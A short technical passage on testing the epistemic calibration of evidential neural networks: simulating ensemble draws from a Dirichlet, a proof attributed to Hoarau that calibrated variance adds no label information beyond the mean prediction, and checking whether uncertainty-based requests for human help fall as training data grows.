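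Applying the test to an evidential network raises another problem, because a single network has no ensemble members. One could simulate them by drawing a random probability from the Dirichlet separately for each input. But averaging these independent draws over a group of 100 inputs removes about 99% of their variance, while the reported variance stays the same. The calibration error would then roughly equal the reported variance, even if the average predictions were perfect. Using the same percentile of every input's distribution for each simulated model would avoid this.

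Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the variance adds no information about the label beyond the average prediction. So if two groups of inputs both have an average prediction of 0.9, the group with the larger variance contains no more errors than the other. The average prediction would then be enough to decide which current predictions to withhold. Epistemic uncertainty would still matter for deciding which labels to collect, but that use depends on how the estimate responds to new data, which the test doesn't examine.

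To check whether more data reduces requests for human help, a developer can train the network on a quarter, half and all of the data, with the same number of updates each time. If the uncertainty threshold works as intended, the share of familiar test cases above it should fall as the data grows. The developer can also add data only for common kinds of case. Requests about a rare kind should then stay at about the same level, because the network has learned little about it.
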